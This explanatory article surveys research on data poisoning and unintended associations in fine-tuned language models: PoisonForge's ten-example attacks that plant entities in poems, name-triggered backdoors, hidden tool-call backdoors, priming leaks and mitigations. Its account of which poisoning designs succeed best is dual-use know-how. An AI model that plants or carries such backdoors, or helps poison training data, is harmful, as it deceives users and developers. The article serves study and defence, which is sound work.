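# Unintended entity associations from narrow fine-tuning of language models, and their use in data poisoning

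## What an entity association is and how fine-tuning can create one

An entity association is a link that a language model has learned between a nameable thing, such as a country, year, animal or person, and a kind of task or behavior. For example, a model might mention the same country in most of the poems it writes, or change its language when a prompt contains a certain name. These links can form during fine-tuning, when a developer further trains an already trained model (the base model) on a smaller dataset. They are hard to find because they also appear on prompts that weren't in the dataset. They can form unintentionally, but an attacker can also create them deliberately by getting a handful of examples into the dataset, which researchers call data poisoning.

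### Fine-tuning in outline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Supervised fine-tuning shifts these probabilities by training the model on examples that pair a prompt with the response the developer wants. One dataset often mixes many kinds of tasks, such as summarizing, translating and writing poems.

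For every pair the training software computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the desired response shrinks. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how single training steps change a network's predictions, gives the usual form:

loss = − Σₗ log π(yₗ | x, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₗ is the token at position l of the response, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, they contribute 0.69, 1.61 and 4.61 to the loss, using natural logarithms. The total is 6.91, and two thirds of it comes from the least expected token. If that token is "Guatemala" in a poem about a harbour, training pushes hardest to make that out-of-place word more likely.

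The sum can also include the prompt's tokens, but many developers leave them out, as does *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on fine-tuned models. The model is then trained to predict only the response's tokens.

The software next works out the gradient, which gives for each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves every weight a little the other way:

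new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times.

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps them fixed and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. The matrix W becomes W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

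*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA reaches the same loss as full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the learning rate is about ten times higher. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Equal loss on the training task therefore doesn't guarantee equal side effects. In PoisonForge, models learned planted content far more readily under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

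### Why a change learned on one prompt affects others

A model has one set of weights for everything. There is no separate compartment for poems, so a step that makes one response to one prompt more likely also nudges the answers to every prompt that depends on the same weights. Ren approximates the effect of a single small step on some other prompt as a product:

change on prompt o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

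Prompt u is the one in the training example, and prompt o is any prompt we observe. G is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities for u and the desired answer. K measures how strongly the model's scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights, so it indicates how similarly the network processes them. A adjusts for what the model already predicts on o, since probabilities must sum to one.

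In a toy version that tracks only a model's score for the word "Guatemala", the score is a + b on poem prompts and b on all other prompts. The word's probability starts at 1%, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on one poem that contains the word raises both a and b by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The score therefore rises by 0.198 on poem prompts and by 0.099 on unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes or summaries.

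If we add training examples from other tasks, in which a different word is correct, each one lowers b by about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and leaves a unchanged. After nearly a hundred such examples, b is back to its starting value but a is still raised, so the remaining preference for Guatemala shows only in poems.

Real networks have no weight labelled "poem", and much of the research concerns which features a learned change depends on. But the role of similarity is visible in small systems. Ren gave an image classifier one deliberately large update on a handwritten 4. Afterwards, the classifier put more probability on the label 4 when shown a 9, but its output for a 0, which looks nothing like a 4, barely changed.

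Something similar happens in language models. Ren fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with their preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities of other responses on 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the correct answer became more likely early in training and less likely later, while scrambled sentences became less likely throughout. But an answer to a different training question kept becoming more likely until the end of training. Ren attributes this to the answer's resemblance to the correct one and to training on that answer with its own question, and hypothesizes that the same effect explains some of the false statements that fine-tuned models make. These are changes in log-probability, and an answer can become many times more likely without ever appearing in the model's output. Still, they show that content learned from one prompt can become more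 likely in response to another, and entity associations develop from this kind of spread.

### Tasks that bring out entities, and entities that bring out behaviour

The link can run from a task to an entity. For example, a company might fine-tune a writing assistant on a dataset in which several of the poems happen to mention Guatemala. If a customer later asks for a poem about a lighthouse, the keeper might be waiting for a letter from Guatemala, and the next customer's poem about autumn might mention Guatemalan coffee. Fine-tuning would have raised the probability that "Guatemala" appears in the response when a prompt asks for a poem, but hardly raised it for other prompts, such as requests for summaries or emails.

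An association can also run from an entity to a behaviour. For example, an assistant might answer in German when a user writes "Michael here, how long should I boil rice?" but in English when Alice asks the same thing. Here the entity is in the prompt, and the chance of a German answer given the name Michael has risen.

Researchers have produced both kinds in the laboratory. *PoisonForge* covers tasks that lead a model to mention particular entities. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Michael in German, using data that contained no German. The direction affects how easily a tester can find the association. A person who reads enough of the poems will eventually notice Guatemala, but the German answers appear only when someone types Michael's name.

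### Accidents and attacks

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended association. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem without them.

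During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. The habit began with reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards some of the model's own outputs over others, so this is not a pure case of supervised fine-tuning. But OpenAI then found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. They had entered the data through model-written text, without an attacker.

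A poisoned example is one that an attacker has deliberately added or altered so that the model learns something its trainer did not intend. The other examples in the dataset are called clean. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The attacker in PoisonForge is the weaker, data-only kind, with no access to the base model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the instructions given to the model when it is used.

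Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf", which no ordinary user would type, so the attacker controlled when the behaviour appeared. Fendley and colleagues also count subtler triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. An everyday name like Michael can also be a trigger, in which case every user called Michael sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

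Task-level poisoning needs no special trigger word. The attacker adds examples of one task, such as poems that mention Guatemala, and afterwards an ordinary request for a poem is enough to bring out the planted content. The task itself could loosely be called a trigger, but there is no string to insert or remove. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) points out that this undermines detection methods that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger phrase, because an auditor knows neither which task the attacker chose nor what content to look for. The examples also look harmless, since a poem can mention Guatemala and still be a good poem.

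The field has no settled terminology. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged, and task-level poisoning fits that description. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning as separate attacks. PoisonForge classifies its own attacks as targeted poisoning.

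### Who could insert the examples

The easiest way for an attacker to get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data is through a public dataset. Fendley and colleagues count over 100,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and a developer may download one without checking its rows. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues also identify outside vendors as a possible source of poisoned data. A company that buys prompt-response pairs relies on the vendor, the vendor's staff and their sources.

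When a dataset builder uses scraped text, anyone who can publish or edit a web page that the builder later copies can add text to the dataset. For fine-tuning, the builder still has to turn that text into prompts and responses, though text from a question-and-answer forum is already close to that form.

According to a NIST presentation, an attacker must poison about 0.001% of the training data to cause failures, and fine-tuning may be susceptible as well. In a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, that share would be a hundredth of one example, so the figure makes sense only for very large collections. PoisonForge mostly adds 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. That is a far larger share, but 10 examples are far fewer than an attacker would need to add to a collection of billions.

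### Attack success rate and spillover rate

To say how strong a planted association is, researchers count responses. The attack success rate is the share of responses to target prompts that show the planted content, and the spillover rate is the same share for all other prompts:

attack success rate = target responses with the planted content ÷ all target responses

spillover rate = other responses with the planted content ÷ all other responses

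Suppose an attacker wants a model to mention Guatemala in poems. A tester collects responses to 500 requests for poems and finds the word in 390 of them, so the attack success rate is 390 ÷ 500 = 78%. Of 500 responses to other prompts, 2 contain the word, so the spillover rate is 2 ÷ 500 = 0.4%. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs a high attack success rate and a spillover rate close to zero.

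The 78% figure is more reliable than the spillover rate. With 500 prompts, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The spillover rate is based on only two hits, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. The average could also hide a higher rate in a single task. The 500 other prompts in PoisonForge come from 50 different tasks, ten from each, so if both hits fell in the same task, the rate there would be 20%.

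Counting mentions can understate or overstate an attack's success. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues search for whole words, so "Guatemalan" does not count as a mention of "Guatemala" and the true success rate may be higher. Some of the content that attackers plant also appears without an attack. Many poems mention birds, for example, so the tester needs the base model's rate on the same prompts for comparison.

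For an association from an entity to a behaviour, only the prompts change. The target prompts contain the name Michael, the other prompts contain a different name or no name, and an answer in German counts as a hit.

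## How ten examples can tie an entity to a task

Ten poisoned examples among a thousand clean ones are enough to make many models mention a planted entity, such as Guatemala, in a large share of their poems. Sun and colleagues measured this with PoisonForge, released in May 2026. They also varied the ten examples systematically, which gives some idea of when and why the link forms.

### The experiment

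The clean data consists of 50 examples from each of 20 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. The ten poisoned examples all come from one additional task, the target. The researchers tried three targets: writing a poem from a title, expanding the summary of an event into a longer story, and writing a story around a list of facts. They chose open-ended writing because a stray "Guatemala" would stand out in a multiple-choice answer.

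GPT-4o wrote the poisoned responses, and a second model scored how naturally the planted word fitted. In one typical setup, the ten examples came to about 3,000 tokens out of 171,000. Training ran through the dataset six times, so a model processed 6,060 examples, 60 of them poisoned.

The clean data contains no examples of the target task, so every poem that a model saw for this instruction contained the planted content. The link might be weaker if a company's dataset already held fifty clean poems, but PoisonForge doesn't cover that case.

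The planted entity is a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In fixed poisoning, every poisoned response contains the same entity, which is "1997", "birds", "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson". In category poisoning, each poisoned response contains a member of the same group, but the member can vary between responses. The groups are years from 1970 to 2025, bird species, Central American countries and male pop singers. The entity appears once or five times per response, and the responses are about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long.

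At 500 words, these choices make 16 designs (four entity types, fixed or category, one mention or five). The researchers tried all 16 on each of 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. Nearly all the runs used LoRA and computed the loss on responses only.

### What the ten examples did

On the poem task, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of responses, averaged over all models and designs. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B with five mentions of varying years. Eleven of the 12 models passed 70% with at least one design, and the other, Mistral-7B, peaked at 57.1%. These peaks are each model's best result out of 16, so the average better represents a typical attempt. The average was lower for event stories (22.0%) and fact-based stories (12.3%), and was about 24% over the three tasks.

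The result depends somewhat on which examples the researchers drew. They repeated the poem experiment with three random draws on three models. The standard deviation was below 7 percentage points for averages over the four entity types, but about 16 points for some single designs.

On other tasks, fewer than 0.5% of responses contained the planted content on average. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either. On three multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge, everyday situations and school science, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by 1.0 percentage point on average. Of the 36 scores, 16 went up, and the largest change was an improvement of 3.4 points.

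That is hardly surprising, since none of these tests involves writing a poem. In *Localize-and-Detect*, an October 2026 paper on auditing such models, Sun and colleagues ran a more relevant check of whether the poems got worse. They compared poisoned models with clean twins, which had trained on the same prompts with the original responses. A judge model scored the writing from 0 to 2, under instructions not to mark it down for an unexpected name. On poems, each poisoned model scored within 0.10 of its clean twin. Both scored well below the base model, so fine-tuning itself had lowered quality and the poison had lowered it little further. On a dialogue task, the poisoned models scored lower than their twins by a median of 0.37. On long stories they scored 0.63 higher, apparently because the clean twins rambled until they hit the length limit.

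Ten examples are not enough for every kind of poisoning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden tool call. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. However, the study counted an attempt as successful only if the behaviour appeared in at least 90% of cases, which only the very best PoisonForge designs would achieve. Adding a country to a poem is also presumably a smaller change to learn than issuing a hidden tool call.

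It is also unclear whether the success rate depends on the number of poisoned examples (ten) or their share of the dataset (1%). A side experiment with 20 poisoned examples raised the success rate in seven of eight designs, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, but it doubled both the number and the share. For backdoors, success seems to depend on the number. *SilentCall* reports that a larger clean dataset gave no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo. If that carries over to task-level poisoning, ten bad poems would be about as harmful among 10,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

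### Mentions, length and position

Mentioning the entity five times per example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7% for a fixed word and from 21.1% to 50.4% for a category. The rate rose for every model and entity type. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a stronger training signal, since each example pushes the model towards the word five times.

The counting method probably contributes too. One mention is enough for a success, so a model that has learned to mention the word five times gets five chances. If those chances were independent, a 16% probability for each would give a 58% probability of at least one mention. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that the word became twice as likely at any given point in a poem.

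Longer responses were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed word, the success rate was 33.7% at 100 words, 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. For "Michael Jackson" it fell from 31.4% to 2.4%. The researchers attribute this mainly to dilution, since one word is a much smaller part of what the model has to learn from a 1,000-word response than from a 100-word one.

They tested this on Qwen-2-7B with poems in which the single mention always fell in the first fifth, or always in the last fifth. At 1,000 words, placing the mention near the start raised the success rate from 15.4% to 55.6% for "Guatemala" and from 13.2% to 45.6% for "1997". The researchers conclude that position-dependent dilution is the main reason long outputs resist poisoning.

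The numbers fit that conclusion only loosely. Placing the word near the end also helped (43.8% and 32.2%), so a predictable position may simply be easier to learn than a varying one. With no fixed position, "1997" did worse at 500 words (4.4%) than at 1,000, whereas dilution should have made it do worse at 1,000. After training with a fixed position, the successful responses contained 8 to 15 mentions per 1,000 words, although each training response was supposed to contain just one. Either the models wrote much shorter poems than the training examples or they repeated the word, and both would make the comparison harder to interpret.

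*Localize-and-Detect* did not reproduce the position effect, but it found that shortening the poisoned responses helped the attack. The researchers took eight designs for long stories, cut the text while keeping every mention of the planted word, and trained on each version three times. The success rate rose by a median of 26 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 47), although one of the three rounds of training produced as many decreases as increases. Cutting the text also makes the planted word denser, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or density matters.

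Length has the opposite effect during testing, because a model that writes more has more chances to use the word. Raising the output limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the median success rate on long stories from 16.7% to 28.9%. A tester who cuts responses off early can therefore miss a link.

### The task, the word and the training setup

Poem prompts average three words, event-story prompts 35 and fact-based story prompts 56, and the success rates fall in the same order. Sun and colleagues suggest that a longer input determines more of the output and leaves less room for stray content. A fourth task, writing dialogue from about 126 words of input, had a success rate of 17.1%, slightly above the fact-based stories despite its longer input.

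Across these four tasks, the rank correlation between input length and success is −0.80. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree and −1 when one reverses the other.) With only four tasks, a random ordering would give a value that low one time in six. GPT-4o's ratings of how much freedom each task allows correlate equally strongly with success, but they add little evidence because they put the tasks in the same order as input length.

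*Localize-and-Detect* suggests that a short output can make up for a restrictive input. With 10 to 50 poisoned examples, the median attack success rate was 65% on a task requiring one short turn of dialogue, compared with 78% for poems and 17% for fact-based stories.

The link depends partly on the wording of the instruction. The test prompts repeat the instruction from the poisoned examples. When the researchers in the same paper rewrote it so that no sequence of four words survived, the median success rate fell from 79% to 53% for poems but barely changed for dialogue (61% to 64%). So the models had learned something about the task beyond its exact phrasing, although the phrasing helped for poems.

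A word's frequency in ordinary text may also matter, though PoisonForge leaves the question open. It estimates that "birds" occurs about 147 million times in web text and "1997" about 114 million times, compared with 7 million for "Guatemala" and 6 million for "Michael Jackson". Success rates for fixed words tend to rise with these counts, with a rank correlation of 0.30 for designs with five mentions. But that correlation comes from only four words of different kinds, and poems tend to mention birds anyway.

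The choice of loss had a larger effect. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss on the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, the average success rate over three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They again attribute the drop to dilution, because the prompts contain no planted word and part of each training step therefore goes into predicting ordinary instructions. But the drop was much larger for Qwen-2-7B (37.1% to 4.4%) than for Gemma-2-9B (33.5% to 26.3%). Both models trained on the same kind of data, so dilution can't be the only cause.

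Model size hardly matters by comparison. Across 864 combinations of model, task and design, its rank correlation with success is 0.06. This doesn't quite rule out an effect, since only two of the models have more than 10 billion parameters. Within the Qwen-2 family, the average success rate on poems rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the same 12 designs produced 4, 6 and 7 attacks with a success rate of at least 60% on Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These differences are small, but they give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

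### Learning a rule or copying examples

To mention Guatemala in a poem, a model only has to reproduce one word. Category poisoning is more informative, because the model might either repeat the particular members it saw or pick up the group they belong to. Sun and colleagues counted which members appeared in the poems, using designs with five mentions:

| Planted category | Members on the researchers' list | Different members in the ten examples | Different members produced (average) | Share of those that were new | Success rate |
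|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1970–2025 | 56 | 7 | 39 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Bird species | 22 | 3 | 12 | 75% | 51.4% |
| Central American countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 52% | 59.4% |
| Male pop singers | 86 | 3 | 7 | 53% | 12.7% |

With years, the models learned a general rule instead of only copying the examples. The ten examples contained seven different years, but the models produced about 39, and even the most frequent, such as 2008, 2003 and 2013, were mostly absent from the examples. Planting years in general also worked better than planting "1997" alone, which reached 64.5%. The gap was much wider on event stories, where years in general reached 82.3% and "1997" reached 23.2%.

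This rule is probably easy to learn. The base model can already write years and place them correctly in sentences, so fine-tuning only has to make dates more likely in a certain kind of text. An anecdote has an obvious place for a date but no particular reason to use 1997, which may be why the gap was so wide for event stories.

With singers, the models mostly repeated names from the poisoned examples, often Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes, and many models never produced a new name. Planting "Michael Jackson" alone worked about four times as well as planting the category (50.4% against 12.7%). Sun and colleagues think names are too varied for a model to infer "male pop singer" from three of them.

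The share of new members in the table doesn't show this difference, because each distinct name counts once, however rarely it appears. Singers (53%) therefore look much like countries (52%). A couple of familiar names dominate the output, which is better evidence of copying.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap between years and names. Almost any recent year counts as a success, but a singer counts only if he is on the list. *Localize-and-Detect* points out that Justin Bieber isn't on the list, although some of the poisoned poems in that study mention him. A model that had learned to bring up celebrities in general would score badly, even though it had learned a rule. Years can also appear without any poisoning. On a task about explaining health claims, one base model wrote one of the planted years in up to 24% of its responses.

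Copying can also spread words that nobody meant to plant. In one attack in *Localize-and-Detect*, the planted category was Central American countries. Costa Rica appeared in 52% of the model's poems, but the word "shiny" appeared in 74%, even though it was in only three of the ten poisoned poems and none of the thousand clean examples. A dataset that nobody has poisoned could just as easily contain a quirk like this.

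### LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning

In PoisonForge, LoRA looks about nine times as vulnerable as full-parameter fine-tuning, with average success rates on poems of 43.1% and 4.7% across three models. Sun and colleagues again point to dilution, saying that the planted content makes up a larger part of LoRA's small update than of a change spread over all the weights. But LoRA also had a higher learning rate (0.0001, compared with 0.00001 for full fine-tuning), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

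A tenfold gap between the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is normal, and Thinking Machines suggests that 15 times may be best in runs of under 100 steps. But PoisonForge used only one rate per method, so either could have been wrong for this dataset even if the ratio was right. Scores on the three standard benchmarks weakly suggest that the rate for full fine-tuning was too low. On average, full fine-tuning moved scores by 0.4 percentage points from those of the original models, and LoRA moved them by 0.8. A model that has changed less has probably learned less from the whole dataset, including the poison.

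*Localize-and-Detect* reports full fine-tuning of 72 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on data with planted names, half at a learning rate of 0.000005 and half at 0.00001. At the lower rate, none of the 36 attacks reached 60% success. At the higher rate, 16 of 36 did, and the best reached 90%. In a separate set with animals, places and years, also at the higher rate, 22 of 54 attacks reached 60%. Full-parameter fine-tuning therefore does not by itself prevent these attacks, and doubling the learning rate can determine whether one works.

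These runs don't contradict the 4.7% figure, because although they used the same higher rate as PoisonForge, the attacker had 50 or 100 poisoned examples instead of ten. LoRA attacks still did better with fewer examples. In the same paper, 11 or 12 of the 18 LoRA attacks with planted names reached 60%, using at most 50 poisoned examples. The poisoned texts differed, so this comparison is rough too. It suggests that LoRA may be more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but by much less than a factor of nine.

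For backdoors with an explicit trigger, by contrast, there is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is more effective than LoRA. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B to make it answer requests it should refuse. The success rates were 85% to 89% with LoRA and 87% to 93% with full fine-tuning. Every rate matches a whole number of successes out of 99, so the differences between the two methods are probably two to six responses.

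The researchers had predicted this direction from a mathematical model in which LoRA's small matrices leave less room for a trigger to work independently of the rest of the prompt. They saw larger gaps, up to 30 percentage points, in a small text classifier, where LoRA was safer even though its learning rate was again ten times as high. So the tenfold difference alone can't explain the PoisonForge result, and the type of attack probably also matters.

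Comparisons of this sort are a known problem in LoRA research. *Learning Rate Matters*, a re-test of nine LoRA variants, notes that researchers often report improvements under fixed or narrowly tuned settings. Settling the question for task-level poisoning would require trying a range of learning rates for both methods on the same ten examples and comparing models that fit the clean data equally well.

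### Predicting the risk from the design

Measuring each of these success rates takes a training run, so Sun and colleagues tried to predict them from the design alone. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each rate as low (under 20%), medium or high (over 50%). The inputs were the model's size, the entity type, the number of mentions, the output length and whether the poisoning was fixed or category.

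The forest worked fairly well on the poem task, classifying 71.2% of cases correctly for models it hadn't trained on. The number of mentions contributed most to its decisions, followed by output length and entity type. On new tasks, accuracy fell to 47.9% for event stories and 37.8% for fact-based stories, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. The forest had learned from poems, the easiest target, so it predicted too much success on the other tasks. For fact-based stories, where the average rate is only 12.3%, answering "low" every time might well have been more accurate.

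The researchers then added the average length of the task's input as a feature and trained on two tasks at a time, testing on the third. Accuracy rose to 74.7% on event stories and 82.6% on fact-based stories. They credit the added feature, but the forest was now also trained on a second task, which may have helped.

More importantly, input length has just one value per task, so it works like a task label. A forest trained on poems (3 words) and event stories (35 words) can only treat fact-based stories (56 words) like event stories, which happen to have similarly low success rates. Likewise, a forest trained on poems and fact-based stories would treat event stories like fact-based ones, since 35 is closer to 56 than to 3. The dialogue task would be a harder test, because it has by far the longest input but a higher success rate than fact-based stories.

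The ranking of attack designs carries over between tasks better than their success rates do. On all three tasks, five mentions generally worked better than one, short outputs were easier to poison than long ones, and singers were the hardest category to plant. A developer could use this ranking to decide which attacks to test for first, but would still have to train and test a model to find out how often they succeed on a new task.

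## How newly learned facts and words leak into unrelated answers

An association can form from a single training text that nobody meant as poison. After learning that joy goes with the colour vermilion, for example, a model may start describing sand and polluted water as vermilion too. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming, a term from psychology for the way one experience affects a person's response to the next. (Chen Sun of Google DeepMind, the first author, is not the Sun of PoisonForge.)

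### Measuring the leak

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places (including Guatemala), three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true facts and dull stories to false encyclopedia entries and shuffled words.

Every text had its own training run. While a model was fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive training steps. The researchers then gave the model sentence openings on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability with its value before training:

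priming score = average over all openings of (probability after ÷ probability before)

The memorization score is the same ratio computed for the keyword in its original text, so it measures whether the model learned that text.

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 1% in the sentence about sand, and from 0.002% to 0.2% in one about polluted water. The ratios are 1,000 and 100, so the priming score, which is their average, is 550. But the model would choose "vermilion" as the next word only 0.6% of the time on average, so a user might not notice.

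In the experiment, the leak was sometimes obvious. One text about hurricanes ended by claiming that people most often associate joy with vermilion. Afterwards, the model wrote that the colour of polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and it also described sand and human skin as vermilion. The leak was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

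### Surprising words leak most

The researchers compared eight properties of a text, including its length, its readability and the model's loss on it, to see which best predicted the leak. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in that text before training. Priming tended to follow when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little priming when it was higher.

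The pattern also appears within each keyword, so it can't come only from the formula, which gives a large score when it divides by a tiny probability. All 110 texts about vermilion share the same test openings and starting probabilities, so their scores can differ only because of what happened in training.

The relation held for two sizes of PaLM 2, FLAN (an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture), Gemma-2B and Llama-7B. It also held when the models trained on Wikipedia instead of Alpaca. The models are small by current standards, but they come from three families with different training data.

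The relation was already clear after three insertions, even when the researchers inserted a text only once every 20 steps. With eight examples per step, the text made up one in 160 examples (about 0.6%), a smaller share than the 1% in PoisonForge. When the researchers inserted two texts with different themes during the same run, each leaked about as much as it did alone.

Surprising words may leak more because they take more learning. To raise a word's probability from 0.001% to 50%, training has to increase its score relative to the alternatives by 11.5, compared with 2.2 for a word that starts at 10%. If part of every increase spills over to similar prompts, surprising words will spill over more. Over the first five training steps, the texts that PaLM 2 memorized fastest also leaked fastest, which fits this explanation. But Llama and Gemma showed no such link, and FLAN differed significantly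 from PaLM 2 even though they share an architecture. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

The leak seems to come largely from changing the weights. When the researchers put an Outlandish text into the prompt instead of training on it, the relation between how surprising a keyword was and how much priming it caused was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords.

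### Two ways to reduce the leak

If surprise causes the leak, making the text less surprising should reduce it. The researchers tested this by adding "stepping stones", more expected words that lead up to the keyword. For example, one text claimed that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first mentions the usual yellow, then describes a bright red-orange, and only then introduces "vermilion". The claim is the same, but the word is no longer very surprising when it appears.

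For each keyword, the researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming. Picking the worst cases exaggerates the improvement, because some probably scored high partly by chance. But ordinary rewrites of the text and added passages about its consequences reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, so the stepping stones do seem to help.

A remaining weakness is that the score counts only the keyword. Stepping stones spread the surprise over several words, so a model might start calling sand "red-orange" and the score would not count it as leakage. The researchers suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related words.

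The other remedy changes the training update and leaves the text alone. After 20 steps, the researchers compared the weights with their earlier values, cancelled the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. Median reductions in the priming score were:

| Model | Stepping stones | Cancelling the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

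Both methods left memorization largely intact, and cancelling the updates didn't make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text. But the reductions are percentages of a ratio, so a 75% cut to a score of 1,000 leaves 250, which is still a strong leak.

The researchers found the second method by accident. They had first kept only the largest 15% of the changes, as others do to compress an update, and both the memory and the leak remained. Keeping the next 15% instead reduced the leak. The largest changes are therefore sufficient for learning a text, but not necessary. Why they account for so much of the leak is unknown. The cut-off also matters, since cancelling 4% of the changes had only a mild effect on PaLM 2.

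Leaks also occur in larger models that learn a fact from many documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents per false fact, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Without precautions, the model mentioned the fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. To reduce this, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a tag that was excluded from the loss. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated text reduced a model's internal bias towards implanted facts but also affected how firmly it believed them.

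### Similar names suffer most

How surprising a text is to a model helps predict how much it will leak, but not which answers will change. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then testing it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new answers. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only familiar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

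The researchers then taught the model invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names resembled those of real places, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the place-like names lowered its score on real locations by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale.

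Two other kinds of name, in which random pieces replaced some of the place-like ones, gave intermediate results. At 10,000 facts, the losses for the four kinds of name were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. This order matched their ranking by how closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory that resembles Ren's approximation for a single training step. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the language model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names by similar vectors. The memory model predicts the order of the losses but not their size. Similarity to real cities was about 60% higher for the place-like names than for the identifiers, while the loss was five times as large.

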